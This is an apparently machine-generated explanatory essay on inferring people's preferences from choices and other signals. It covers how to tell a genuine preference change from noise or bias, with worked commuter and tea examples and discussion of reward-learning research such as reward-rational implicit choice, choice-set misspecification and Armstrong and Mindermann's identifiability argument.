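# Evidence beyond choices for telling a changed preference from noisy behavior

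## Why choices alone cannot tell a changed preference from noise

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Economists use it to estimate what travelers would pay for a faster train, psychologists to test theories of decision making, and engineers to train artificial intelligence (AI) systems on people's judgments. All three groups usually assume that a person's wants stay fixed during data collection. When someone starts choosing differently, that assumption may be wrong. The cause may be preference change (also known as drift), a lasting change in what the person wants. It may instead be behavioral noise, which includes slips, inattention and random variation around unchanged wants. Or a systematic bias may have appeared or disappeared. Such a bias is a regular departure from choosing what one wants, such as taking whichever option comes first on a list.

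An adviser who mistakes noise for a changed preference will adjust their advice to random choices, while one who misses a real change will keep serving a preference the person has given up. Avoiding these errors is the reason to look for non-choice evidence, which is any signal about preferences other than the choices in dispute, such as a statement, a rating, or the time a decision took. A short formula shows why this evidence is needed.

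### The noisy-choice model

Suppose a person chooses repeatedly between two options, A and B. Give each option a reward, a number for how good it is for that person (economists say "utility"), and write Δu for the reward of A minus the reward of B. In the most common model, the probability of choosing A is

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·Δu)).

The rationality coefficient β sets how strongly behavior follows reward. At zero, the person chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the person always takes the better option, as *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out. At values in between, people make mistakes, more often when the two options are close in reward. Economists call this formula the logit model, statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model, and AI researchers call it Boltzmann rationality. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes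 it as the standard model of human decisions in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune language models on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs.

Now take a commuter who can go by train (A) or by car (B). In spring the commuter takes the train on 90% of mornings, in autumn on 60%. Turning the formula around gives β·Δu = ln(P/(1−P)), so the product β·Δu was 2.20 in spring and is 0.41 in autumn. The data fix the product and nothing else. Several stories fit equally well:

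| | β | Δu | β·Δu | Chance of taking the train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | 1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 90% |
| Autumn, if the train has lost its appeal | 1 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Autumn, if the commuter has grown careless | 0.185 | 2.20 | 0.41 | 60% |
| Autumn, if both have happened | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 60% |

Ten thousand more autumn mornings would make the 60% estimate more precise, but the last three rows would still fit the data equally well. A model in this situation is called unidentifiable. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) defines the term to mean that two different settings of the model's parameters produce the same behavior, even in an infinite, exhaustive data set.

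Researchers who fit such models to travel and consumer surveys have known about this problem for decades and call it scale. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain that two sets of estimates may differ because of different tastes, different amounts of error, or both. They were writing about differences between people, but the algebra is the same for one person at two times. Some researchers hoped that more elaborate models could estimate taste and scale separately from choices. Hess and Rose argue that these models are the old one rewritten, and that any better fit comes from more flexible statistical distributions. Hess and Train (2017) add that the parameter labeled "scale" in many of these models captures every source of correlation in the data, so nobody should read it as a measure of noise. Davis, Burton and Kragt,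 in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, list published papers that contain this mistake.

### What choices can settle

Choices are more informative when the options differ in several respects. Suppose the commuter weighs travel time and cost, and the analyst varies both. Each fitted weight is again the true weight multiplied by β, but β is the same for both, so it drops out of their ratio. If the fitted weights go from 2 for time and 1 for cost to 1 and 0.5, the ratio is still two to one, and the commuter may be noisier or may care less about both time and cost. If they go to 0.5 for time and 1 for cost, no change in β can explain the new ratio. Under this model, the commuter's preference has changed and now gives cost more weight than time.

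If all the weights fall by the same proportion, the ranking of the options doesn't change. The ambiguity is therefore harmless when the only question is which option the commuter prefers. It matters when the train is compared with something outside the data, such as moving house, because that comparison depends on the strength of the preference.

All this depends on having the right model of the noise. *Time will tell* (2018) states the general result that without assumptions about how the noise is distributed, an analyst can learn nothing about preferences from noisy choices, and with suitable assumptions an analyst can reach any conclusion about them. No one can observe that distribution directly.

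Noise alone can reverse a person's usual choice, as an argument adapted from *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper compares a direct choice with a stated valuation, but its argument also applies to one kind of choice made on two occasions. Suppose a lottery ticket is worth exactly $10 to someone, both today and next month, and each time the person can have $11 in cash instead. The person acts on a momentary value of $10 plus an error, and takes the cash if that value is below $11. This month the error is +$2 one time in ten and about −$0.22 otherwise, so the person takes the cash 90% of the time. Next month the error is +$2 six times in ten and −$3 otherwise, so the person takes the cash 40% of the time. Both errors average zero, and the ticket is worth $10 to the person throughout. Other errors that average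 zero can produce any pair of percentages strictly between 0 and 100.

The remedy is to restrict the noise. O'Donoghue and colleagues prove that if errors are symmetric, meaning as likely to push one way as the other by any given amount, then a stable preference keeps the person's choice probability on the same side of 50%. The commuter's fall from 90% to 60% could therefore still be noise, but symmetric noise alone could not explain a fall to 40%. The logit formula already includes this restriction, so lowering β moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. Symmetry is a common assumption. It is plausible for slips of the hand, but much less so for a tired person who keeps reaching for the familiar option.

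### Asking the same question twice

A better way to measure noise is to repeat the question. *MARTER* (Birnbaum and Wan, 2020) describes a design that presents each choice problem at least twice in a session, scattered among similar problems, and brings the person back for further sessions on other days. The analyst attributes contradictory answers to the same problem within one short session to error, but contradictions between sessions may also reflect a change in the true preference.

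The arithmetic for a single question is short. Let e be the chance of error on any one answer. Two answers in the same session disagree when exactly one of them is an error, which happens with probability r = 2e(1 − e). Let c be the chance that the true preference differs between two sessions. Then answers from different sessions disagree with probability

R = r + c(1 − 2r).

An error rate of 10% gives r = 18%. If answers from different sessions disagree 30% of the time, then c is 0.12/0.64, or about 19%. So the analyst can estimate both quantities from the choices of one person, and without the logit formula. (For numerical ratings, a related method uses three waves of measurement.)

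This approach relies on a different set of assumptions. True preferences must stay constant within a session, and people must not answer the second time by recalling their first answer. If they remember and repeat themselves, r comes out too low and the analyst infers changes in preference that never happened. *Note on Birnbaum and Wan 2020* tested the first assumption by simulating data in which preferences shifted within sessions, and found the analysis robust to certain violations. In *Separating response variability from structural inconsistency*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) applied the approach to individuals. This requires a lot of data from each person, and according to *Individual true and error model* (2020), such experiments often need several sessions of an hour or more each.

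Also, c does not distinguish a bad mood that lasts all Tuesday from a lasting change in preference. The spacing of the sessions helps somewhat. If people's moods vary independently from day to day, their choices should differ no more between sessions a week apart than between sessions a day apart, whereas gradual drift would make the differences grow with the gap. Birnbaum and Wan report that in earlier experiments people reversed their choices less often between sessions that were close together, and they model this with parameters that drift slowly from one session to the next. This pattern is the best evidence that choices can provide, but a slow change in how someone decides would produce the same pattern and need not involve a change in what the person wants.

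### When biases can change as well

Repeating a question exposes errors that vary, but not an error that a person makes in the same direction every time. If a restaurant moves its desserts to the first page of the menu, a regular customer might start ordering dessert at every visit, and give the same order if asked twice in one visit. The customer's behavior has clearly changed and within-session noise is zero, but the orders don't show whether the customer has come to like desserts more or just tends to order from page one.

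Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this worry. They split behavior into a reward, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns the reward into behavior and includes all of the person's biases and limitations. They assume the observer knows the person's policy perfectly, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation, which is far more than any real observer knows. They then ask which pairs of planner and reward produce that policy.

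Any reward can be paired with a planner that reproduces a person's policy exactly, because the planner can be the rule "do what this person does, whatever the reward". When the person's behavior changes, an observer can therefore keep the same reward and fit one planner to the policy before the change and another to the policy after it. An observer who places no limits on the planner never has to conclude that a preference changed.

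Most of the paper explains why preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out such planners, contrived as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward, and they give three absurd pairs. In the first, the person wants nothing and simply follows the policy. In the second, the person wants to perform exactly the actions he or she performs, and is perfectly rational. In the third, the person wants to avoid every one of those actions and is perfectly irrational. Given the policy, each pair takes only a few extra lines of code. Every acceptable pair must itself generate the policy, so its program cannot be much shorter than the programs for these three.

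A sensible account, by contrast, has to be long. It must record that people are subject to anchoring (in one experiment, the last digits of a social security number shifted what people would pay for goods), and also how strong the effect is, for whom, and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. Worse, for any sensible account there is another of about the same length in which the signs of both the reward and the planner are flipped, so that the person wants the opposite of everything and acts against those wants. Preferring simpler accounts therefore doesn't help us decide between the two.

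The proof that the absurd pairs are close to the shortest possible holds for any programming language in which a few basic operations take little code. The claim that sensible accounts are longer is a conjecture, which the paper supports with qualitative arguments. The theorem also concerns an observer who assumes nothing about human rationality, whereas every working analyst assumes something. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude only that observers need "normative assumptions", beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, which they cannot get from behavior alone. People infer each other's wishes fairly well, so they must already share such assumptions.

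Inferring a changed preference from changed behavior requires assuming that the person's biases stayed the same or changed in a known way. An appendix to the paper gives the example of a person who behaves one way normally and another way after manipulation, for instance by advertising. The person may be rational throughout and want different things in the two conditions, or may want the same things in both but no longer act on those wants after the manipulation. Both explanations predict the same behavior. Noisy-choice models avoid this problem only by assuming that every departure from maximizing reward is random.

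A second appendix uses a poker example to suggest how evidence beyond choices could help. Alice is playing against Bob and calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and have judged from his confident manner that he holds the better hand. These opposite desires lead to the same choice. But because she would use different information in each case, an observer who could see how she reached her decision would know what she wanted.

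### The kidney-allocation study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a study that should distinguish changed preferences from noise if choices alone can. Participants saw pairs of hypothetical patients and chose who should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years of life gained, number of dependents, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these appeared twice in every session, with the order of the features and the position of the patients shuffled so that participants would not recognize them. Sessions were on average about 45 hours apart. The results cover the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions. Only 132 completed all five.

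On the repeated comparisons, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time on average, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored the same patient. They were less consistent when their fitted weights made the choice close or when they drew on many features, and modestly less consistent when they took longer to answer. Keswani and colleagues interpret these associations as a sign that the instability is more than random noise.

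More frequent flips in close calls do not show that a preference changed. In the noisy-choice model, choices flip more often when the utility difference Δu is small, even if nothing about the person changes. Measuring closeness with fitted weights is also a problem, because each fitted weight is the person's actual weight multiplied by β. Someone who answers carelessly has a low β, so their fitted weights are small and they appear to find every comparison close.

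To look for change in the way people decided, the researchers fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session and checked how often the models from two sessions agreed, allowing for chance agreement. They then split the participants at the median twice, once on the steadiness of their repeated answers and once on the steadiness of their models:

| Group | People | Repeated answers | Fitted models | Pattern across sessions |
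|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 147 | stable | stable | few features to begin with, fewer later |
| C2 | 49 | stable | unstable | more features than C1 at first, fewer later |
| C3 | 55 | unstable | stable | many features throughout |
| C4 | 153 | unstable | unstable | many features throughout, with shifting weights |

People in C4 also answered faster than those in C3, which suggests less deliberation.

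A smaller study that came before this one gives some idea of how much of the model instability is real. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) fitted models session by session in the same way, to 19 people in one experiment and 52 in another. Models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80 to 81% of all possible comparisons. Models fitted to artificial answers generated from a fixed rule agreed only about 88% of the time, so more than half of the apparent instability can arise from fitting a model to 60 answers. Boerstler and colleagues read the remaining gap as evidence that people changed how they decided. But their artificial respondent made no errors, and a real person with fixed preferences and ordinary noise would also fall short of 88%. The shifting weights in C4 are open to the same doubt, because the measure of shift adds up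 the differences from session to session and so can only rise.

Two findings are harder to explain by constant noise. First, agreement between a person's models declined as the time between sessions grew. The correlation was weak, at −0.12, but neither fitting error nor unchanging carelessness would produce it. Keswani and colleagues also trained neural networks to predict each person's choices, and a version of the language model GPT-2 on everyone's pooled answers. One of the individual networks had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in C4 than in C1, while the gap for GPT-2 was 5 points. Noise alone would produce such gaps, because random choices can't be predicted. The second finding is that when the researchers trained the individual network on one session and tested it on later ones, its errors in C4 increased with distance from the training session in three of four cases. Something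 about these people was changing, but it could have been their values or their patience.

Each repeated comparison appeared twice within every session, as the method of Birnbaum and Wan requires. But Keswani and colleagues' stability score pools all the answers to a comparison, within and between sessions, and they report no separate figures. The 6–20% is therefore a mixture of error and change in unknown proportions. Comparing the rate of disagreement within sessions with the rate between sessions would give an estimate of each.

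Participants who finished all five sessions also scored and ranked the features by how much each influenced their decisions, and could describe their strategy in words. The researchers compared these reports with the importance of each feature in the fitted models. The scores matched the models worst for the people with the most stable answers, in C1 and C2, who had named more features as important than their choices seemed to use. That difference between groups was only just significant (p = 0.05), and the groups did not differ reliably on rankings or written strategies. People may overstate how much they consider, or a model fitted to a few hundred choices may miss a feature that seldom changes the decision, and it is hard to tell which explains the mismatch. People gave these reports only once, at the end, so the researchers could not compare their stated priorities before and after a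 change.

Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices, even over several sessions, do not reveal why an individual changed. For example, people in their groups C1 and C2 came to rely on fewer features. Perhaps they were tired and made less effort, in which case an AI system built to follow their values should ignore the later answers. Or perhaps practice had taught them what they really cared about, in which case it should follow the later answers instead of the earlier ones. Both explanations fit the same choices. Even the relative weights, the most useful evidence that choices offer, do not settle which explanation is right, because fatigue that makes people skip the minor features changes the ratios just as a change of values would. The researchers call for data on people's reasons.

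### What a further signal has to supply

Adding another kind of data does not automatically help. Suppose that in both seasons the commuter also rates how much better the train is than the car, and that the average rating is k·Δu, where k is how strongly the ratings respond to the preference. The average is 8 in spring. If k stays the same and the average is still 8 in autumn, then Δu is unchanged too, and the fall from 90% to 60% comes from a lower β. If k stays the same but the average drops to about 1.5, in proportion to the fall in β·Δu, then a change in preference explains the whole fall.

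This works only if the rating depends on what the commuter wants now. A commuter who repeats an old opinion out of habit will say 8 whatever has happened. The rating must also go wrong in different ways from the choices. Suppose the exhaustion that makes the commuter careless in the morning also flattens the ratings, so that k falls in the same proportion as β. The average then drops to 1.5 although the preference has not changed, and the ratings reinforce the mistaken reading of the choices. An advertising campaign for cars may similarly bias both what people drive and what they say about trains, in which case agreement between the two is very weak evidence of a changed preference.

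A new signal, such as a rating, can be less precise than the choices and still be useful, provided that its errors have different causes from errors in the choices. A signal that bears only on β can also help. Hess and Rose hold that choices alone can never separate random differences in taste from random differences in scale, but they accept that additional measurements tied to scale should make this possible.

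Some evidence on whether errors differ between kinds of measurement comes from O'Donoghue and colleagues, who reanalyzed experiments in which the same people both chose between gambles and put values on them. Their estimates imply that choices are noisier than valuations if preferences are the same under both methods. Linking each person's choices to that person's valuations also made the test much more powerful. When they compared only the overall proportions, they could reject stable preferences in 12% of 424 experiments; with linked data and the assumption that tastes and errors follow normal distributions, they rejected them in roughly 80% of 84 groupings of the same data. Those rejections concern differences between methods, not between dates, and they warn that a failure of the assumptions would also produce them. An analyst who adds a second signal also needs a model of its errors,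 and for sentences, corrections or reaction times that model is far less familiar than the logit curve. One general approach is to treat each signal as a noisy choice with its own β, and its success depends on whether the two coefficients rise and fall together.

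## Treating every human signal as a choice that reveals reward

The noisy-choice model describes someone picking between options. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) extend it to other behavior, such as saying "I've gone off coffee" or pushing a robot's arm aside, by treating what a person did as a choice from among the things they could have said or done. One formula then covers sentences, pushes and button presses, so an analyst can combine the evidence from them. The paper is about robots that learn what people want, but the mathematics applies to any signal about preferences. AI researchers still work within its framework, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

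### From a signal to a probability

The analyst starts with the choice set, C, which contains everything the person could have done. When someone compares two products on a screen, the analyst can see both options. When someone demonstrates a route to a robot, the analyst has to guess which other routes they could have shown.

Rewards belong to outcomes, though, and a sentence or a button press is not an outcome. So the analyst also needs a grounding function, ψ, a rule that translates each option in the choice set into the outcome it stands for. In robotics that outcome is usually a trajectory, the full sequence of the robot's positions and actions. The probability that a person with reward r gives signal c is then

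P(c | r) ∝ exp(β·r(ψ(c))),

where ∝ means that the analyst divides by the sum of the same expression over all the options in C, so that the probabilities add up to one. With two options this is the logit formula again.

Jeon and colleagues justify the exponential form as follows. Suppose a person settles for options that are good enough, so that their reward falls short of the best available by ε on average. Many patterns of choice would produce that shortfall. The formula above describes the one with the greatest entropy, which assumes nothing further about the person, and each ε corresponds to exactly one β. This argument supports using the formula when the pattern of a person's errors is unknown, but it is not evidence that the errors have no pattern.

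To learn from a signal, the analyst gives each candidate reward a prior probability P(r) and applies Bayes' rule:

P(r | c) ∝ P(c | r)·P(r).

The exact calculation is often infeasible when there are many candidate rewards. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) lists common shortcuts, including sampling and modeling rewards as weighted sums of features.

### A comparison, an off-switch and a sentence

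A household robot has to carry a tray to the kitchen, and can either cross the rug or go around it. (The rug comes from the paper, but the numbers are illustrative.) Delivery is worth 3 to the owner if the robot goes around and 3 − k if it crosses, because crossing leaves dirt. With β set to 1, the analyst wants to know whether k is 1 or 5.

Suppose the owner compares the two routes and picks the one around the rug. The choice set is the two routes, which differ in reward by k, so the owner makes this choice 73% of the time if k is 1 and 99% of the time if k is 5. The comparison hardly helps to tell a mild dislike from a strong one. It also gives no information about the value of delivery, since both routes end in the kitchen.

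Now suppose the robot starts across the rug and the owner switches it off. The choice set is pressing the switch or doing nothing. Doing nothing stands for the rest of the planned route, worth 3 − k, and pressing stands for the robot staying where it is, worth 0. The owner presses 12% of the time if k is 1 and 88% of the time if k is 5. The press multiplies the odds of a strong dislike by 7.4, while the comparison multiplies them by 1.4. The press is a cruder signal, but it is stronger evidence because the owner gives up the delivery by pressing, and few people would do that over a mild dislike.

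A sentence stands for all the outcomes compatible with it, and its reward is their average. "Keep off the rug" is compatible with going around and with not moving at all. Suppose the owner wants either the delivery (going around has a reward of 2 and staying put 0) or for the robot to stay put (0 and 2). The average is 1 in both cases, so the literal meaning is not enough to tell which the owner wants. But the owner could have said "Stay where you are", which stands only for staying put. If those two sentences make up the choice set, an owner who wants the delivery says "Keep off the rug" 73% of the time, and one who wants the robot to stay put says it 27% of the time. Linguists call this pragmatic reasoning, and the formula is equivalent to the rational speech acts model, a standard model of it.

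The paper lists ten kinds of signal, one of them hypothetical. Some, including praise and blame, fit only after changes to how earlier researchers had modeled them. Earlier experiments had found that people reward and punish a robot relative to what they expected of it, so Jeon and colleagues take blame to stand for the performance the person expected. Suppose the actual performance is worth 5 and β is again 1. Someone who expected 3 praises it 88% of the time, while someone who expected 7 praises it only 12% of the time. A user whose expectations have risen will therefore complain more about the same service, even though their preferences haven't changed.

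### Adding signals, and adding time

To combine several signals, the analyst multiplies their probabilities:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | r) = P(c₁ | r) × … × P(cₙ | r).

Each factor has its own choice set, grounding function and β. This product rule holds if the signals are independent given the reward, meaning that once an analyst knew what the person wanted, a mistake in one signal would not help predict a mistake in another.

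Jeon and colleagues assume that the reward r stays fixed, and so do their successors. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) learns a single reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and stop signals, and its training procedure ignores the order in which the signals arrived. This is convenient if the reward is fixed, but the order is the evidence that a preference has changed. If a commuter takes the train on a hundred mornings in spring and drives on a hundred in autumn, fitting a fixed reward would make the commuter look indifferent between the two.

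The remedy is to give the reward a date. Write rₜ for the reward at time t. All signals from that time share rₜ but keep their own β, and the prior for rₜ combines what the analyst believed before with some probability that the preference has changed since:

P(rₜ | signals at t) ∝ P(c₁ | rₜ) × … × P(cₙ | rₜ) × P(rₜ | earlier signals).

We can then use statements, as we used the commuter's ratings, to distinguish a weaker preference from more careless choosing, unless β falls for both statements and choices at once.

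Suppose someone who usually orders coffee orders tea. Before the order, the analyst put the probability that the person's preference had changed at 10%. The reward of coffee minus that of tea is +2 if the preference is unchanged and −2 if it has changed. Orders are fairly noisy, with β = 0.5. Later that day the person says they now prefer tea, and the analyst treats such statements as less noisy, with β = 1.5.

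| Evidence | Chance of it if changed | Chance of it if unchanged | Probability of change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 10% |
| Orders tea (β = 0.5) | 73% | 27% | 23% |
| Then says "tea" (β = 1.5) | 95% | 5% | 86% |
| The same statement, if its β is really 0.5 | 73% | 27% | 45% |

With these rewards, each signal in favor of a change multiplies the odds by exp(2β). The odds start at 1 to 9. The order multiplies them by 2.7, and the statement multiplies them by 20. If the person had said "coffee" instead, the statement would have divided the odds by 20 and lowered the probability to 1.5%. The difference between 86% and 45% comes entirely from the β the analyst assigns to the statement, and neither the order nor the statement can be used to determine what that β should be.

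### Choosing which signal to ask for

An analyst who can choose what to ask for can use the same formulas to predict which answer would teach them most. The usual measure is expected information gain, the average reduction in uncertainty about the reward over all the answers the person might give. In the tea example, a 10% chance of change amounts to 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Observing one order would remove 0.06 bits on average, while asking for a statement would remove 0.30 bits if its β is 1.5, but also only 0.06 if its β is 0.5. (How much an answer would improve a decision is a separate quantity, the value of information.)

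Jeon and colleagues tried this on simulated grids, where a program could request either a demonstration or a comparison at each step. It did best by requesting demonstrations first and comparisons later, for fine-tuning. But the simulated person never made mistakes. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, repeated the calculation for people with different values of β and found that for a sufficiently noisy person, comparisons are more informative than demonstrations from the start. Someone who demonstrates carelessly can take any of a large number of uninformative routes, whereas a comparison offers only two options, and the analyst can choose both to be informative. So there is no fixed best order for requesting signals.

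Other researchers have changed the criterion for choosing a signal. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) also considers the cost of each format and the probability that the person will answer in the format requested. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) recommends the signal with the largest worst-case gain across all possible answers.

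People often choose which kind of signal to give, and Jeon and colleagues point out that this "meta-choice" is informative too. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its route has rejected all the corrections. Jeon and colleagues apply the same formula to the choice of channel. The probability of using a channel rises exponentially with the average reward of the outcomes the person would produce through it, and a separate coefficient, β₀, represents how well people choose channels. In simulations of a robot crossing a grid that contained lava, accounting for the meta-choice improved estimates of the reward. For example, when every available correction led through lava, pressing the off switch became stronger evidence that the person wanted to avoid lava.

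The benefit depends on people choosing channels in this way. When the simulated person picked a channel at random (β₀ = 0), a robot that assumed otherwise formed badly wrong beliefs. When the person chose with at least moderate care, an inexact value of β₀ did little harm. The paper advises dropping the assumption for people who choose channels poorly.

A person may switch from one kind of signal to another because their preferences have changed or because the effort each signal takes has changed. A customer who used to write complaints and now cancels without complaining may have come to value the service less, but the company may also have added a one-click cancel button, or the customer may be tired of writing. The basic model leaves out effort, although Jeon and colleagues note that an analyst could add it.

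### Mistakes about the choice set

Suppose the café in the tea example had run out of coffee, leaving tea as the only option. The person would then have ordered tea whether or not their preference had changed, so the probability of a change should have stayed at 10%. An analyst who did not know the coffee had run out would have wrongly raised it to 23%.

Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, study what happens when an observer is wrong about which options a person considered. In their opening example, a shop sells a cheap, plain pack of peanuts and an expensive, flashy pack with fewer peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy pack and buys it. An observer who assumes that the shopper considered both will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. If the shop later moves the plain pack to eye level and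 the shopper switches, the same observer will conclude that the shopper's preferences have changed, when only the shopper's attention has.

Freedman and colleagues simulated demonstrations on small grids and gave the robot a wrong choice set, meaning a wrong set of options that the person could have demonstrated. They measured regret, the true reward lost compared with a robot that had the right choice set. Median regret was zero for every type of mistake, but the means varied widely. When the assumed set contained all the person's real options plus a better one that the person did not have, mean regret was 0.228. When the assumed set contained such a better option but left out some of the real ones, mean regret was 2.059, and the worst case was 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst option in the assumed set, which leads the robot to infer the opposite of what the person wants.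 For example, a person who has only bad routes takes the one with slightly less lava. If the robot compares that route only with shorter routes that have less lava, it infers that the person likes lava.

The paper proves that assuming the wrong choice set causes zero expected regret if the person would give the same signal from either set and if the real and assumed sets are equally likely to be swapped. It recommends assuming a large choice set when in doubt, because this makes the reversal less likely, although the peanut shopper example shows that a set can also be too large.

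### Mistakes about β

Ghosal and colleagues examined β, the other quantity the analyst has to supply. Researchers often set it to 1 or another convenient constant for every kind of signal. The paper proves three results about assuming the wrong value. If the person makes no mistakes, the true reward is among the best-fitting ones whatever β the analyst assumes. The higher the assumed β, the more confident the analyst becomes. If the person does make a mistake, the probability the model assigns to that mistake under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β grows, so the analyst becomes confident in the wrong reward. The paper therefore recommends erring toward a low β.

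That advice needs care when the question is whether a preference has changed, because underestimating β then favors the conclusion that it hasn't. The argument that a low β does little harm assumes that all rewards are equally likely beforehand. An analyst who starts with a 10% chance of change and sets β too low will stay close to 10%, and will keep serving the old preference after the person has said it is gone.

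It is better to measure β than to assume a value. Ghosal and colleagues told people what to aim for, observed how well their signals served that goal, and fitted a separate β to each kind of signal. In simulations with very noisy people, the fitted values led to much better estimates than a default of 1, and nearly matched the results with the true values. In a study with seven users, fitting β also helped with demonstrations, which the researchers had made difficult with slippery controls. It made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit of fitting β was especially large when the program could choose which kind of signal to request.

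When simulated people were systematically biased, fitting β helped if they gave too little weight to the future or too much to intense moments, but not if they were too optimistic about what would happen. Under some strong biases, all the candidate rewards fitted the behavior about equally well, and no value of β could have picked out the true one. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that treating a biased person as merely noisy harmed reward inference far more than the bias did when the analyst knew about it.

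Calibration with an assigned goal is also limited for statements, because it measures only how accurately someone communicates a goal they have just been told. Someone who says "I prefer tea now" may be wrong about their own preference, and this calibration cannot detect that error. β may also change over time. If a person has become careless between spring and autumn, or has started telling the interviewer what the interviewer wants to hear, the β measured in spring will make the new signals look more reliable than they are.

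### Does combining signals work?

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared six kinds of feedback: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions, and preferences between descriptions. They used ten simulated tasks, mostly making a robot walk or a car drive, and a program generated all the feedback from a known reward. The two kinds based on descriptions generally gave the best results, and descriptions also held up best when the researchers added noise. In every task, some other kind of feedback at least matched comparisons, the standard choice for training language models.

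These results are weak evidence of what people gain by using words, because a "description" in the study was a number, the average true reward of a cluster of similar situations, and averaging on its own removes noise. Combining all six kinds of signal was not reliably better than using one. Averaging the six learned rewards worked as well as the best single kind in one walking task, but no better than the typical single kind in another.

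Metz and colleagues trained six separate models and averaged them. Baur and colleagues applied the product rule directly, using all the signals to infer one reward, and this worked considerably better than averaging. They also tested the method when the model of one signal is wrong, for example because the assumed β is too high. When comparisons, ratings or stop signals were corrupted, the combined method kept at least 90% of its performance, while a model that relied on a single corrupted signal could lose 90%. When demonstrations were corrupted, the combined method kept only 38% to 50%. Extra signals protect well against an error in one of them, unless that signal carries most of the information. The people in these experiments were simulated too, and when the researchers corrupted several signals at once, the errors were independent.

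Errors in real signals are often linked. In the tea example, suppose that half the time people justify what they have just done, so that anyone who has ordered tea says they prefer it. The other half of the time they answer with β = 1.5, as before. The statement then has a 98% chance of being "tea" if the preference has changed and a 52% chance if it has not. The probability of change rises from 23% to only 36%, compared with 86% under the product rule. Moods, advertisements and a wish to seem consistent can all link what people say to what they do. Because the product rule counts each linked signal as new evidence, collecting more of these signals makes the analyst more confident without making the estimate more accurate.

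### The planner problem again

The choice set, the grounding function and β together make up what Armstrong and Mindermann call a planner, so their theorem seems to apply fully here. Statements are also behavior, so adding them to the data only gives the planner more to explain. If someone's orders and statements have all switched from coffee to tea, either their reward or every β may have changed sign, and the signals would be the same in both cases.

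Even a signal as simple as pressing an off-switch is compatible with different planners. Jeon and colleagues treat the press as a choice between pressing and not pressing. Ghosal and colleagues treat it as a choice among all the moments at which the person could have stopped the robot. Baur and colleagues treat it as an event that becomes more likely as the robot's poor moves add up, rather than as a choice. These models lead to different conclusions from the same press, and the press alone doesn't show which model is right.

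Asking people how far to trust their signals does not avoid this problem. The post *Normative assumptions* considers training a system on statements that people have labeled as lies or half-truths, but objects that the labels are themselves human statements and may mislead in the same ways. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people's judgments of their own values and rationality change with trivial things such as question order, and that people tend to overlook their own biases.

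The reply is that an analyst needs some assumptions but not very strong ones. Suppose a person answers many either-or questions in three ways, by choosing, by stating a preference and by rating. Suppose also that the errors in the three are independent and equally likely in both directions. For each kind of signal, let a be the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones. Then for any two kinds, the share of questions on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their two a's. If this difference is 0.42 for choices and statements, 0.28 for choices and ratings, and 0.54 for statements and ratings, then

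a² for choices = 0.42 × 0.28 / 0.54 ≈ 0.22,

so a is about 0.47 and choices are right about 73% of the time. The analyst has learned how reliable the choices are without ever observing the true preferences. Only the sign of a remains open, because three signals that were all usually wrong would agree just as often. To settle it, the analyst has to assume that people are honest and competent more often than not. That is a normative assumption in the sense of Armstrong and Mindermann, who themselves hope that a few minimal assumptions will be enough.

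The assumptions need not be exactly true either, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). The paper first proves that a tiny error in the model of the person can cause a very large error in the inferred reward, but the proof relies on a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions the analyst observed. It then shows that, under a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Roughly, the condition rules out people who become less likely to choose an option as its reward rises and then more likely again. Simulations and human data from a simple video game agreed with this second result. However, the paper assumes that the right model would identify the reward, which Armstrong and Mindermann dispute, and it cannot show that a particular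 analyst's assumptions are roughly right.

Independence is the more likely of the two assumptions to fail. The analyst can test it by adding a fourth kind of signal, because errors that only some of the signals share will usually make the four reliability estimates inconsistent with each other. The test can't detect an error common to all four. For example, someone who has wrongly convinced themselves that they prefer tea will order it, praise it and rate it highly. Whether to call that a bias or a new preference is partly a matter of judgment, and *other versions of no free lunch in value learning* argues that no simple definition can separate the two without relying on human judgment.

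## Statements and corrections as evidence of what someone wants now

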